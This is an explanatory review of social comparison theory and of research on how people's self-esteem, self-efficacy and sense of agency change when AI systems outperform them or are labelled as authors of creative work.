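# Self-esteem threat and upward social comparison when people work with more capable AI

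## What are upward comparison and self-esteem threat?

Upward comparison means comparing oneself with someone or something that performs better, and downward comparison means comparing oneself with someone or something that performs worse. Social psychologists have studied both since the 1950s, because people often have no other way to tell how good they are at something. An unfavourable comparison can challenge a person's positive view of herself. Psychologists call an event or information that does this a self-esteem threat, or self-threat in many papers.

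Suppose a competent, experienced analyst at an insurance company spends a day working out why two forecasts of the same losses disagree, and finds the error. A colleague then gives the same files to an AI system, which produces the right answer in seconds. The analyst may go home feeling worse even though her own answer was also right, and exactly what she feels worse about matters a good deal.

She may doubt her task-specific self-efficacy, which is her belief that she can do a particular kind of task, in this case reconciling forecasts. She may doubt more widely that she can handle the demands of her job, which is a matter of general self-efficacy. Or the doubt may extend beyond her abilities to her self-esteem, her overall evaluation of her own worth. Psychologists measure self-esteem both as a trait, a person's usual level over the years, and as a momentary state, which a bad afternoon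 can lower without changing the trait.

Logically, her belief that she can do the task should be the least threatened. She solved the problem, and another solver's speed is no evidence that she can't. Her rank changed at five o'clock, but her ability didn't. However, people don't fully separate the two, and when they ask whether they are good at something, they very often mean whether they are better at it than others.

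A threat to self-esteem is also different from a loss of self-esteem. The threat is a challenge to a person's favourable view of themselves, and whether self-esteem then falls depends on how the person responds. Someone who defends that view well may score the same on a self-esteem questionnaire an hour later as someone who never felt challenged.

### Whom people compare themselves with

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the founding theory of social comparison in 1954. He proposed that people have a basic drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They use an objective measure when one exists, as a runner uses a stopwatch. Otherwise they compare themselves with other people, preferably similar ones. They do this less as the gap between them and the other person grows, and less still if the other person differs in some way that would explain the gap. A 60-year-old runner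 can easily dismiss losing to a 20-year-old. Noba's *Social Comparison*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, gives the example of professional athletes, who measure themselves against other professionals far more than against amateurs.

Festinger proposed that people want to keep improving their abilities, which he called "a unidirectional drive upward". Opinions have no such direction. They are also easier to change, since a person can drop an opinion at will but can't run faster just by deciding to. Someone who keeps coming off worse and cannot improve can stop comparing. Festinger expected hostility or disparagement to accompany stopping, at least when further comparison would have been unpleasant.

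Thomas Mussweiler, a German social psychologist, later broke comparison into steps. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023), a review he co-wrote, describes them. A person starts with a standard, someone to compare herself with. She then finds an attribute on which the two can be compared, such as exam results or fluency in meetings. Finally, she judges herself against the standard on that attribute.

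People choose comparison standards less deliberately than Festinger's theory implies. A conversation or a recent encounter may bring someone to mind, so people can end up making comparisons they would not have chosen had they thought about it. Mussweiler and Ruter (2003), in *What Friends Are For! The Use of Routine Standards in Social Comparison*, proposed that people often skip the search for a suitable standard and use a routine one, someone they have compared themselves with many times before. A doctor who measured herself against her flatmate throughout medical school may still do so at forty, even if the comparison is no longer informative.

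### Contrast and assimilation

The sequence ends in a self-rating, which can move away from the standard (contrast) or towards it (assimilation). After meeting a better performer, a person rates herself lower if contrast occurs and higher if assimilation occurs.

Mussweiler (2003), in *Comparison processes in social judgment*, attributed the difference to what comes to mind. A person first forms a quick impression of whether she is broadly like the person she is comparing herself with. If they seem alike, she looks for similarities; if they do not, she looks for differences. In both cases she mostly finds what she is looking for. A junior lawyer who thinks of a celebrated partner as someone like herself will recall that they went to the same law school and that her own last brief was rather good. If she thinks of the partner as very different from her, she will recall a motion she lost. She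 already had all of these memories, and the comparison changed only which ones she used.

On this account, a moderate gap and a shared category (same profession, same year group) favour assimilation, while an extreme gap or a different category favours contrast. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) found that contrast was by far the dominant reaction and that it most strongly affected people's estimates of their own ability. When experimenters varied participants' standing relative to others, the standardised effects on these estimates ranged from −0.65 to −0.75, where negative values mean movement away from the standard. Prompting people to think about differences also produced contrast, while prompting them to think about similarities produced very weak assimilation, and even that depended on the correction used for publication bias.

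Few of these experiments included a control group that made no comparison, so a typical estimate describes the difference between people who compared upward and people who compared downward, not how far upward comparison lowers someone from their starting point. In the studies that did have such a group, upward and downward comparison had effects of similar size in opposite directions, which suggests that upward comparison accounts for about half of the difference.

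Gerber and colleagues also found that people free to choose between a better and a worse standard strongly preferred the better one if nothing had threatened them first. So people seek out the comparison that is most likely to make them feel worse about themselves. One possible explanation is Festinger's upward drive, since a better performer is more useful to study, even if the comparison lowers one's mood.

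Unkelbach and colleagues object that the meta-analysis ignored how extreme the standards were, which is the very thing that should decide between assimilation and contrast. Researchers like starkly superior and starkly inferior standards, because nobody can then mistake which way is up. A literature built from such standards will overestimate contrast. Their alternative is to vary the standard continuously and look at the shape of the resulting curve. If *s* is the distance of the standard from the person or thing under judgement, the predicted shift in the judgement is

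shift = *a·s* − *b·s*³

with *a* and *b* both positive. For small distances the first term dominates and the judgement moves towards the standard. The pull peaks at *s* = √(*a*/3*b*) and then weakens, and beyond *s* = √(*a*/*b*) the second term wins and the judgement moves away.

Barker and Imhoff, whose experiments the review describes, tested this with computer-generated faces. Participants judged a neutral face shown beside another face, which varied in 81 steps from four standard deviations below average to four above. For extraversion, the curve matched the prediction, with assimilation within roughly one standard deviation. For trustworthiness, the judgements never reached outright contrast, and for dominance there was virtually no assimilation. In later studies, the researchers traced these irregularities to the wording of particular questions, and the expected curve returned when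 they drew their questions from a longer list.

The methodological point is good, but the experiments used strangers' faces, so they show how a standard shifts judgements in which the judge has no stake. The shifts were also no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. When people rate their own ability, contrast still seems more likely, though much of the evidence comes from wide gaps between the person and the standard.

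Mussweiler's account implies strong contrast when the standard is extreme, while Festinger's implies that people will not compare themselves with someone so far above them. An unchanged average self-rating after an encounter with a vastly better performer could therefore mean either that no comparison took place or that assimilation and contrast cancelled out.

### Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model

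Neither account explains why a friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's, or why it is sometimes a pleasure. Abraham Tesser, an American social psychologist, developed his self-evaluation maintenance model to explain this and stated it most fully in 1988. He assumed that people try to maintain or raise their self-evaluation, and that their relationships with others affect it. In his model, the effect of another person's performance depends on the performance gap (how much better the other did), relevance (how much the activity defines the self) and closeness (how strong the felt bond is, whether through family, friendship or similar characteristics).

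An activity's relevance to a person's self-image determines whether another's success at it hurts or pleases her. In the comparison process, someone outdoes her at an activity she regards as part of who she is, and her self-evaluation suffers. Tesser and Millar (1988), in *Some affective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes*, state that this threat grows with the closeness between the two people. In the reflection process, the activity is not part of her self-image, and she shares in the other's success. This benefit also grows with closeness.

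Suppose Marta and Ines share an office and have been friends for years. They both speak at a conference, where Marta's talk is poorly received and Ines's wins a prize. If Marta thinks of herself as a gifted speaker, the model predicts a sharp threat to her self-esteem.

The prediction reverses if giving talks is less relevant to how Marta sees herself. If she thinks of herself as a programmer and gives talks only because her manager makes her, the same gap and the same friendship would raise her self-evaluation, and she would tell people at dinner that the prizewinner sits at the next desk.

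The threat also depends on closeness. If Marta prides herself on her speaking, but Ines works in another city and the two have barely met, the model still predicts a threat, though a milder one than if they were close. If Ines is a near stranger and speaking means nothing to Marta, the model predicts little effect on Marta's self-esteem.

A rough shorthand, which is not Tesser's own equation, puts the four predictions on one line:

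change in self-evaluation ≈ closeness × gap × (1 − 2 × relevance)

with closeness and relevance running from 0 to 1. With closeness at zero, or no gap, nothing happens. As relevance passes one half, the sign turns from plus to minus.

Tesser's and Mussweiler's theories make different predictions about Marta and Ines, who have the same job, office and training. By Mussweiler's reasoning, so much similarity should lead Marta to look for what they have in common and rate herself higher. By Tesser's, it should make the prize harder to bear. Both effects are possible, because Tesser's theory concerns how close two people are and Mussweiler's how alike they are, and a person may rate her speaking more highly while feeling worse about herself. Where the theories do conflict, the evidence favours Tesser, at least for abilities that people care about, because Gerber and colleagues found that similarity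 prompts produced only weak assimilation, the upward shift in self-rating that Mussweiler predicts.

The model also predicts how people will respond to the threat, because they want to protect their self-evaluation. They can reduce the threat by changing any of the model's quantities. Marta can distance herself from Ines by taking lunch at a different hour or letting the friendship cool. She can care less about the activity and decide that conference speaking was always shallow. She can also narrow the performance gap by practising or by getting in Ines's way, or persuade herself that the gap is smaller than it looked because the jury paid attention only to Ines. Her choice matters more to her career than the threat does, because practice makes her a better speaker, whereas caring less may lead her to give up talks altogether.

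Tesser and Smith tested the least attractive of these predictions in 1980. They recruited pairs of male friends and put two pairs in each group. The men played a game in which one guessed a word while the other three chose clues from a list that ran from easy to hard. The experimenters told half of the groups that the game measured important verbal skills and leadership, and told the other half that it did not. The procedure ensured that the first men to guess did badly. Those men could then choose whether to help a friend and a stranger by giving them easier clues.

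When the game supposedly measured something important, the stranger got more help than the friend in 10 of 13 sessions. When it supposedly measured nothing, the friend got more help in 10 of 13. Both results match the model's predictions, and they are more persuasive than questionnaire answers because they show what the men did. But the numbers are small. If every session were a coin toss, ten or more out of 13 would happen about once in 22 tries, so neither result is convincing alone. Twenty or more predicted outcomes out of 26 would happen about once in 210 tries. The experiment did not measure self-esteem, so the motive is inferred from the behaviour.

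### Measuring the threat

More recently, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people how they saw themselves straight after a comparison. Their paper, *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness*, reports three experiments with students at Chinese universities. In the second, 164 students read about a fictional student with excellent results, read about one with poor results, or read nothing. They then rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that they felt good about themselves, that they were confident in their abilities, and that they could handle unexpected events. The researchers reversed the ratings, averaged them, and treated the result as an indirect sign of threat.

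The score was 3.71 after upward comparison, 2.93 in the group that read nothing and 2.53 after downward comparison. The first two differ by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for reading a few paragraphs about a fictional person. When the scale is reversed so that higher is better, the students who had compared upward still rated themselves at about 4.3 out of 7 on average, just above the midpoint.

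It is less clear which belief fell, because the measure averages one statement about self-esteem with two that are closer to general self-efficacy. The insurance analyst would need to tell these beliefs apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how far their measure differs from momentary self-esteem or from a sense of competence. None of the three statements concerns a particular task. Unlike the control group, the two reading groups had also just rated themselves against the fictional student on learning ability and likely success, and having to state their own inferiority may have added to the effect. The experiment is only a partial test of Tesser's model. The activity was relevant and the gap was large, but the students had no bond with the person described, and the researchers varied neither relevance nor closeness.

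The study mainly examined how threatened people then treat a bystander. Students chose an object from a set, such as three blue pens and one black one, knowing that an anonymous partner would choose after them. Taking the black pen left the partner with no choice of colour. In the first two experiments, students who had compared upward took the unique object more often than the others. On a stricter score, which adjusted for the objects people liked anyway, the differences between groups were in the same direction but were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Students with higher threat scores were also less considerate, but this link is a correlation because the researchers did not manipulate threat separately from comparison. If the effect is real, it looks more like preoccupation or bad temper than an attempt to close the performance gap, since the partner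 was not the star student.

Before the comparison in the third experiment, 144 students did short tasks meant to turn their minds either towards growth and aspirations (a promotion focus) or towards duties and avoiding loss (a prevention focus). Under a prevention focus, threat was much higher after upward than after downward comparison. Under a promotion focus, the difference was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Students with a promotion focus may have seen the better student as an attainable role model, which would be a step towards assimilation, but the researchers did not measure this. The tasks also shifted the students' focus only slightly, from 4.33 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale.

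### High and low self-esteem under threat

Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. Vohs and Heatherton (2004), in *Ego Threat Elicits Different Social Comparison Processes Among High and Low Self-Esteem*, reversed the usual order by threatening people first and then measuring how they compared themselves with someone else. Forty-three male undergraduates filled in a scale of trait self-esteem and took a word-association test. Some got an easy version and were told it was only a trial run. The rest got a version so hard that the most common score was no more than one out of twelve. The experimenters presented it as a valid intelligence test that predicted future earnings, marked it in red, and showed these men an invented national average of 7.2, so the threat was itself partly an upward comparison. Each participant then talked for ten minutes with a stranger, who was working for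 the experimenters, and rated himself against the stranger on traits such as sophistication and dominance.

Trait self-esteem made no difference to these ratings among the men who had taken the easy test. It made a large difference among the threatened men, with those high in self-esteem rating themselves above the stranger and those low in self-esteem rating themselves below him.

In threatened men with high trait self-esteem, momentary self-esteem then rose from 68.8 after the test to 76.8 after the comparisons, about the level that unthreatened men with high trait self-esteem had shown at the start. In threatened men with low trait self-esteem, it stayed at 65. Measuring self-esteem only after the comparisons would therefore have missed the test's effect on the men with high trait self-esteem.

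The comparisons may not deserve all the credit for that recovery. Vohs and Heatherton never withheld the chance to compare, so confident people may simply bounce back within ten minutes of pleasant conversation. Only about 22 men were in the threatened group, too, and all of them were students. Still, the split helps with one finding of the meta-analysis, that downward comparison is not the dominant choice even under threat. If some threatened people look down while others look up, neither direction will dominate on average. (The parallel is loose, because these men rated themselves against a partner whom they had not chosen.)

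A second study found the same pattern with 49 men who compared themselves aloud, on camera, with other people they knew. Another 49 men each watched one recording and rated how likeable the speaker was, from 0 to 100. Without a threat, speakers with low and high self-esteem scored about the same, at 75 and 73. After a threat, those with low self-esteem scored 83 and those with high self-esteem scored 56. The more a speaker placed himself above others, the less viewers liked him, but the test of whether these comparisons explained the drop did not reach statistical significance.

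## Do people compare themselves with AI as they do with other people?

Festinger, Tesser and Mussweiler all wrote about people comparing themselves with other people. Two of the three quantities in Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, relevance and the performance gap, apply fairly easily to a machine. Forecasting is as relevant to the insurance analyst's self-image when an AI system also does it as when a colleague does, and the gap between her performance and the AI system's is at least as easy to measure. The third quantity, closeness, is harder to apply because an AI system is neither a friend nor a relative.

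### Is an AI close enough to matter?

Tesser's idea of closeness combines similarity with a felt bond. People can feel a bond with an AI system, but they don't think AI systems are much like them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities on agency, the capacity to plan and act, and on experience, the capacity to sense and feel. They rated AI systems above inanimate objects but below ants on agency, and they thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. By Festinger's reasoning, a difference that large makes a defeat easy to dismiss, just as a 60-year-old runner can dismiss losing to a 20-year-old.

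People can come to feel close to a partner they are told is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. Either people or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers separately varied whether they told students the partner was a human or an AI. After the more intimate version of the conversation, closeness averaged 4.17 for partners labelled human and 3.72 for partners labelled AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness had grown by 1.2 points under the human label and 1.0 points under the AI label.

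So the AI label made the students feel only slightly less close to their partners. But the language model was answering as a fictional 25-year-old student with personal details to share, and most people don't encounter AI that way at work. A system that reconciles forecasts produces no personal conversation, so the analyst probably feels less close to it than these students felt to their partners.

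Low closeness reduces the predicted threat but doesn't eliminate it. In the rough shorthand given earlier, closeness multiplies the performance gap, so an AI one sixth as close to the analyst as a colleague is would threaten her as much as the colleague does if its lead over her were six times as large. Festinger would instead expect a gap that large to reduce the threat, because people stop comparing themselves with someone so far ahead.

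People's accounts of human partners suggest that the bond matters in practice, though more for some than for others. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) studied physical activity by pairing participants with people or AI agents. Human partners were often a strong source of comparison. Some participants competed with them, others were merely curious, and a few didn't care.

### A rival, a tool or part of oneself

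The analyst's reaction also depends on whom she credits for the AI's answer. If she sees the system as a rival, Tesser's comparison process applies and her self-evaluation falls. She can then defend herself as Marta could, for instance by finding fault with the answer. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a paper on journalism and communication students, takes this view, treating AI as a standard against which students judge their own ability.

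If an analyst sees the AI system as a tool, its speed should not affect her self-evaluation, just as a carpenter doesn't compare her arm with a power saw. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes a similar pattern in AI-generated art, where the person who wrote the prompt remains the author as long as viewers regard the software as a passive instrument, like a brush or a camera. A colleague who uses the same system better might still hurt the analyst's self-evaluation. *Inspired or entitled?* applies Tesser's model to coworkers whose performance AI has improved, and predicts that such a coworker will inspire people whose interests are tied to hers and threaten people who compete with her.

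The analyst may also count the AI's output as her own. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) argues that people tend to see their mastery of AI, and what the AI can produce, as part of their own abilities, and then compare what each person achieves with AI's help. If so, a better system should raise her self-evaluation, at least until she notices that her colleagues all have it too.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by relevance, meaning how much each person cares about the activity. If people see AI as a rival, those who care most should feel worst after it succeeds. If they see its output as their own, those who care most should feel best. If they see it as a tool, caring should make little difference. People could also take pride in the AI as they would in a successful friend, which Tesser calls reflection, but only if they felt some closeness to it and did not care much about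 the activity. The average effect across all these people could easily be zero.

### The same joke under two labels

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether people treat AI as another performer. It reports seven main experiments, six of them preregistered, and four supplementary ones, with a total of 6,801 participants between June 2024 and February 2025. Participants were recruited online in the United States and Britain. In a procedure lasting one to three minutes, they see a piece of work and read that either generative AI or another survey taker made it. They then rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent they could have done better, and also rate the creator's ability.

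The work was identical under both labels. An AI system had written the joke, which was about an antidepressant. The drawing showed an open hand with an eye in its palm. The poem was a lesser-known one by Robert Frost. Half the participants thought an AI had written it and half thought an anonymous survey taker had, and both groups judged whether they could write a better one.

| What participants saw | Confidence, AI label | Confidence, human label | Difference in standard deviations | Author's ability, AI label | Author's ability, human label |
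|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 4.63 | 5.78 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 | 3.88 | 4.56 |
| Story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 | 2.86 | 3.77 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 | 3.85 | 4.56 |
| Weak or strong caption (Study 4) | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| Story about rain (Study 5) | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 | 2.80 | 3.56 |
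| Factual text about rain (Study 5) | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 | 5.04 | 5.19 |

For every piece of creative work, people were more confident and thought less of the author when the work was labeled as AI-made. Reich and Teeny conclude that the label prompts a downward comparison, in which people see themselves more favorably because they believe AI is less creative than a person. Participants who knew more about generative AI, or had seen more of its output, were no less confident than other participants after reading the poem with the AI label.

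Study 5 is the best evidence for this explanation because it varied the kind of work as well as the label. People thought AI and a survey taker were about equally good at writing a factual paragraph, and on that task the label did not affect confidence.

The statistical evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Reich and Teeny's estimates imply that perceived ability accounts for between about a tenth and just over half of the label's total effect, depending on the experiment, so much of the effect may have other causes. They tested one other possible cause, that people thought the joke was worse when it carried an AI label, and found that perceived quality explained the effect less often than the author's perceived ability did.

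The comparative question is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks poorly of an AI's joke can say that she would have written a better one without having changed her mind about her own sense of humour. The cartoon experiment gets round this because participants then wrote captions and rated how funny these were, with no reference to the earlier author. Those who had seen the AI label rated their own captions higher, at 3.52 against 3.16. This difference of 0.22 standard deviations is about half the size of the effect on the comparative question. Three research assistants who didn't know which label each participant had seen found the two sets of captions equally funny, and rated both below 2 out of 7 on average.

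The extra confidence had a small effect on behaviour. After reading the story about rain, participants could volunteer to write their own. Of those who had seen the AI label, 23.5% were willing, compared with 14.5% of those who had seen the human label. This difference is somewhat meaningful because paid survey takers have good reason to finish quickly, although the experiment let volunteers leave without writing anything.

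The experiments can't show whether seeing AI's creative work makes people more confident than they were before, because their baseline is a human label. No group in the main experiments rated its ability without having seen anyone's work. The AI label may have raised confidence, the human label may have lowered it, or both may have lowered it by different amounts. The meta-analysis by Gerber and colleagues had the same problem.

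The label also mattered much less than the quality of the work. In Study 4, participants saw either a weak caption ("Back up, cat") or a much funnier one about nine lives and six bullets, again labeled as written by a person or by AI. Confidence was 0.85 standard deviations higher after the weak caption than after the strong one, and 0.24 higher with the AI label than with the human label. The two effects did not interact. If they simply add, people were less confident after a strong caption labeled as AI's (about 2.9 on the scale) than after a weak one labeled as a person's (about 3.9). This is probably the more important result for people who work with a system whose output is nearly always strong.

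### Once people believe that AI is better

Reich and Teeny argue that people's confidence depends on how able they believe the AI to be, so AI isn't necessarily good for confidence. If people come to believe that AI writes better jokes than a survey taker, labeling a joke as AI-written should leave them less confident than labeling it as human-written.

Two of the supplementary experiments, with 800 participants each, tested part of this by changing what participants believed about the source. One described the source as having more or less emotional depth, and the other as more or less authentic. Participants were less confident when the description was more flattering. This was equally true whether the source was a person or an AI, so people seem willing to revise their opinion of a machine's creativity much as they revise their opinion of a person's. That makes it harder to argue that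 they will always see creativity as uniquely human.

However, the AI label still raised confidence overall in both experiments. The evidence covers tasks at which people thought AI was worse and one at which they thought it was about equal, but none at which they thought it was better. The prediction for a superior AI is therefore an extrapolation from these results.

This pattern may not hold as AI becomes more capable. Reich and Teeny argue that comparison requires at least moderate similarity, and that AI is similar enough because people see it as partly human. They add that AI may lack the close similarity that lets a person assimilate to a better performer. If they are right, a superior AI would discourage people as a better colleague does, but would never inspire them as a colleague sometimes can. People will instead stop comparing themselves with AI and see it as a different kind of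 thing if Festinger's view of large gaps is right. These experiments also measured beliefs no later than February 2025, and people who have since watched AI improve may already hold different ones.

### Evidence that machines threaten less than people

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but that the preference reversed when they imagined losing their own job. Participants associated replacement by a robot with less threat to the self but more threat to their economic future. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that the threat to the self was consistently the stronger of the two, which is why people imagining their own replacement preferred the robot.

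*Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that being replaced by a robot threatens self-worth less because people compare themselves less with machines. The research consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people, some of whom had recently become unemployed. The threat was also milder when the replacement was a person who relied on technology such as AI. Participants seem to have given the technology some of the credit and so felt less hurt by the person using it. This casts some doubt on the idea that a colleague's AI-assisted success hurts as much as any other success.

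Most participants were imagining a job loss, and being replaced by a robot differs from being replaced by a colleague in ways other than social comparison. For example, an employer may choose a robot on price alone, whereas hiring another person involves judging one candidate against another.

*How Does Collective Self-esteem Influence Confrontational Behaviors and Emotional Responses*, a preprint on contests between people and AI, also starts from the finding that people are less aroused, engaged and threatened when their opponent is a computer. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a person. Fear of being judged is different from comparing badly, so a machine could relieve the first without affecting the second.

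People may even seek unwelcome information about themselves when it doesn't come from another person. *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, a preprint, reports five preregistered studies with 266 participants, mostly or entirely students in Israel. The researchers registered the two replications after collecting the data but before analysing it. In the first study, 58 psychology students rated themselves on a list of traits. A week later, they filled in short questionnaires on 16 of these traits and received invented scores. Some scores matched the student's own rating, and others were about 30 points higher or lower on a 100-point scale.

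The students then marked how much they wanted to retake or avoid each questionnaire. Marking "do not care" earned the full bonus of 0.7 shekels, about 20 US cents, and marking any preference cost them part of it. On a scale from −100 (avoid) to 100 (retake), questionnaires that had contradicted them averaged 17 and those that had agreed with them averaged −16. The students gave up 15.7% of the possible bonus to retake the unflattering questionnaires and 5.8% to retake the ones that had overrated them. The researchers had predicted that students would prefer agreement, but they found the opposite, both here and in a second study with 59 students and some negative traits added to the list.

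The students may have been curious, or they may have wanted to correct the unflattering scores, which they thought were the least accurate, by retaking the test. In the third study, they could not retake it. Fifty students chose, trait by trait, whether they would later receive their own earlier rating or a score from a supposedly validated algorithm. When both options paid the same, they chose the algorithm in 89% of trials. When the algorithm's score paid 0.2 shekels and their own rating paid 0.7, they still chose the algorithm in 74%.

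That rules out the wish to correct a score, but the only alternative to the algorithm was a number the students had supplied themselves earlier in the session. Choosing the algorithm over something they already knew shows only that they were not afraid of it. None of the studies included a human evaluator, so the claim that people are braver with machines rests on a contrast with older research, in which people getting feedback from human evaluators preferred to have their self-image confirmed. An algorithm that scores someone's shyness also has not outperformed her at anything, so these studies are evidence about threat from information about oneself and only indirectly about threat from comparison.

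### Changing what counts as human

A person may feel no rivalry with a particular chatbot and still be uneasy about what chatbots in general can do. Psychologists call this distinctiveness threat, the sense that the boundary between one's own group (here, humanity) and another is blurring. The idea comes from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and how those groups differ from others.

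In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people respond to AI by revising their idea of what makes us human. They divided human attributes into those that AI shares and those distinctive to people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, lists ten of each. The shared ones include using logic, using language, remembering things and detecting sounds, and the distinctive ones include having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each human attribute is to being human.

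People who read the article about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who read about trees did. The researchers had also expected them to rate attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic and language, as less essential, but the two groups rated these similarly. This pattern appeared in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, which were run before ChatGPT made AI a common topic.

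In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still primitive, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive robots.

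The second experiment repeated this without a control group and added traits related to experience, such as having desires and emotions. The text about capable robots again lowered the ratings of agency, from 5.27 to 4.85, but the ratings of experience stayed at just over 6. The text also made people feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring, though that feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in agency ratings. In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues manipulated the feeling directly by telling participants either that robots' behaviour amounted to agency like ours or that it did not. The difference was in the expected direction but small, at 4.63 against 4.84.

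People who decide that agency was never the essence of humanity seem to react much as Marta did when Ines outdid her and she decided that conference speaking was always shallow. Social identity theorists call the group version of this defence social creativity. Santoro and Monin's participants did something slightly different. They still valued logic but found other things to be proud of, as if Marta still cared about speaking but had decided that being a good friend is what really counts.

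Xu and colleagues offer two reasons for the conflict with earlier work. They suggest that earlier studies used abilities people had long associated with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so the importance people gave those abilities had little room to fall. They also note that both groups in their own second experiment read about robots, so both may already have rated experience near the top of the scale. The second reason is plausible, but the first is a less convincing explanation of Santoro and Monin's result, because their shared attributes also included logic, language and communication, which are close to the abilities Xu and colleagues used.

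The wording of the questions may explain more of the disagreement. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability is to being human. Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. A participant who has just learned that robots can plan may move towards the robot end of that scale without thinking planning is any less important in people. Even after participants read about capable robots, their average rating stayed on the human side of the midpoint. The two sets of experiments also differ in country and date, so the cause of the disagreement is still uncertain.

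Neither set measured what participants thought of themselves. A programmer can conclude that logic is not what makes us human and still be just as proud of her own logic, so that conclusion would not protect her self-esteem from an AI that programs better. Comparison with AI can also change how people see each other. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when a machine shows social and emotional abilities, people attribute more of a mind to it and then judge real employees to be less human, assimilating them to the machine. When the machine had abilities that no human could have, people judged employees to be more human.

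## Does being outperformed by AI lower confidence in one's own ability?

Reich and Teeny studied tasks at which people thought AI was worse than a person or about equal. To test upward comparison, researchers need people who believe an AI has just beaten them. *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI of an experiment of the same name, describes one way to do this. Participants played a visual reasoning game against a supposed AI and were then told that they had won or lost. The researchers had invented the times on the results screen, so the outcome did not depend on how well participants had played.

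Participants then rated their self-efficacy, their anxiety about AI and their sense of agency, which the psychologists Schubert and Endres define as "perceiving oneself as the cause of an action or its effects". Sense of agency is about control, so it differs from self-efficacy, which is belief in one's ability.

| Measure | Winners | Losers | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | −0.94 | below .001 |
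| Task-specific self-efficacy | 3.63 | 3.30 | −0.33 | .008 |
| General self-efficacy | 3.73 | 3.80 | +0.07 | .531 |
| AI anxiety | 2.34 | 2.40 | +0.06 | .706 |

The difference in sense of agency is 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. OwnYourAI also reports the first two differences as reductions of 19% and 9%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. The summary does not give the number of participants.

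Losers doubted their ability at the game but not their ability in general. The means and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in general self-efficacy from about 0.15 points lower among losers to 0.29 points higher. Even a 0.15-point drop would be less than half the difference in task-specific self-efficacy, so the doubt probably didn't extend far beyond the game. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reading about an excellent student lowered ratings on a measure similar to general self-efficacy. The results may differ because academic success probably matters more to students than a puzzle game, but the two experiments also used different questions.

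The players had little evidence of how good they were at the game apart from the result, unlike the insurance analyst, who had solved her problem. A player who lowers her estimate of her ability after losing may simply be learning from feedback. The experiment did not measure self-esteem, so it can't show whether losing also made people think less of themselves.

### Losing to an AI, or just losing

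Everyone in the experiment played against a supposed AI. The results show that people who lose to an AI feel less able than people who beat one, but people who lose to another person might feel just as bad. To isolate the AI's contribution, researchers would need to add groups that won or lost against a human and then calculate

extra effect of an AI opponent = (winners − losers against an AI) − (winners − losers against a person)

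For task-specific self-efficacy, the first bracket is 0.33. If the second were also 0.33, the opponent being an AI would make no difference. If the second were 0.50, losing to an AI would lower self-efficacy less than losing to a person.

Tesser's model predicts the milder effect because people feel little closeness to an AI. The researchers behind the game had reason to expect a stronger effect on sense of agency, arguing that unexpected outcomes reduce it and that people don't expect to lose to a machine at something they regard as human. How unexpected a loss is depends on the task. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that people think AI is at least as capable as humans in science and maths, and some players may have seen visual reasoning the same way.

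If the extra effect of an AI opponent were half the size of the difference between winners and losers, the larger experiment would need about 16 times as many participants to detect that effect equally reliably. The expense is probably one reason researchers so often leave out the human opponent.

The experiment also had no group that played without learning the result, and neither did most of the studies that Gerber and colleagues reviewed. Losing may therefore account for only about half of the 0.33 points.

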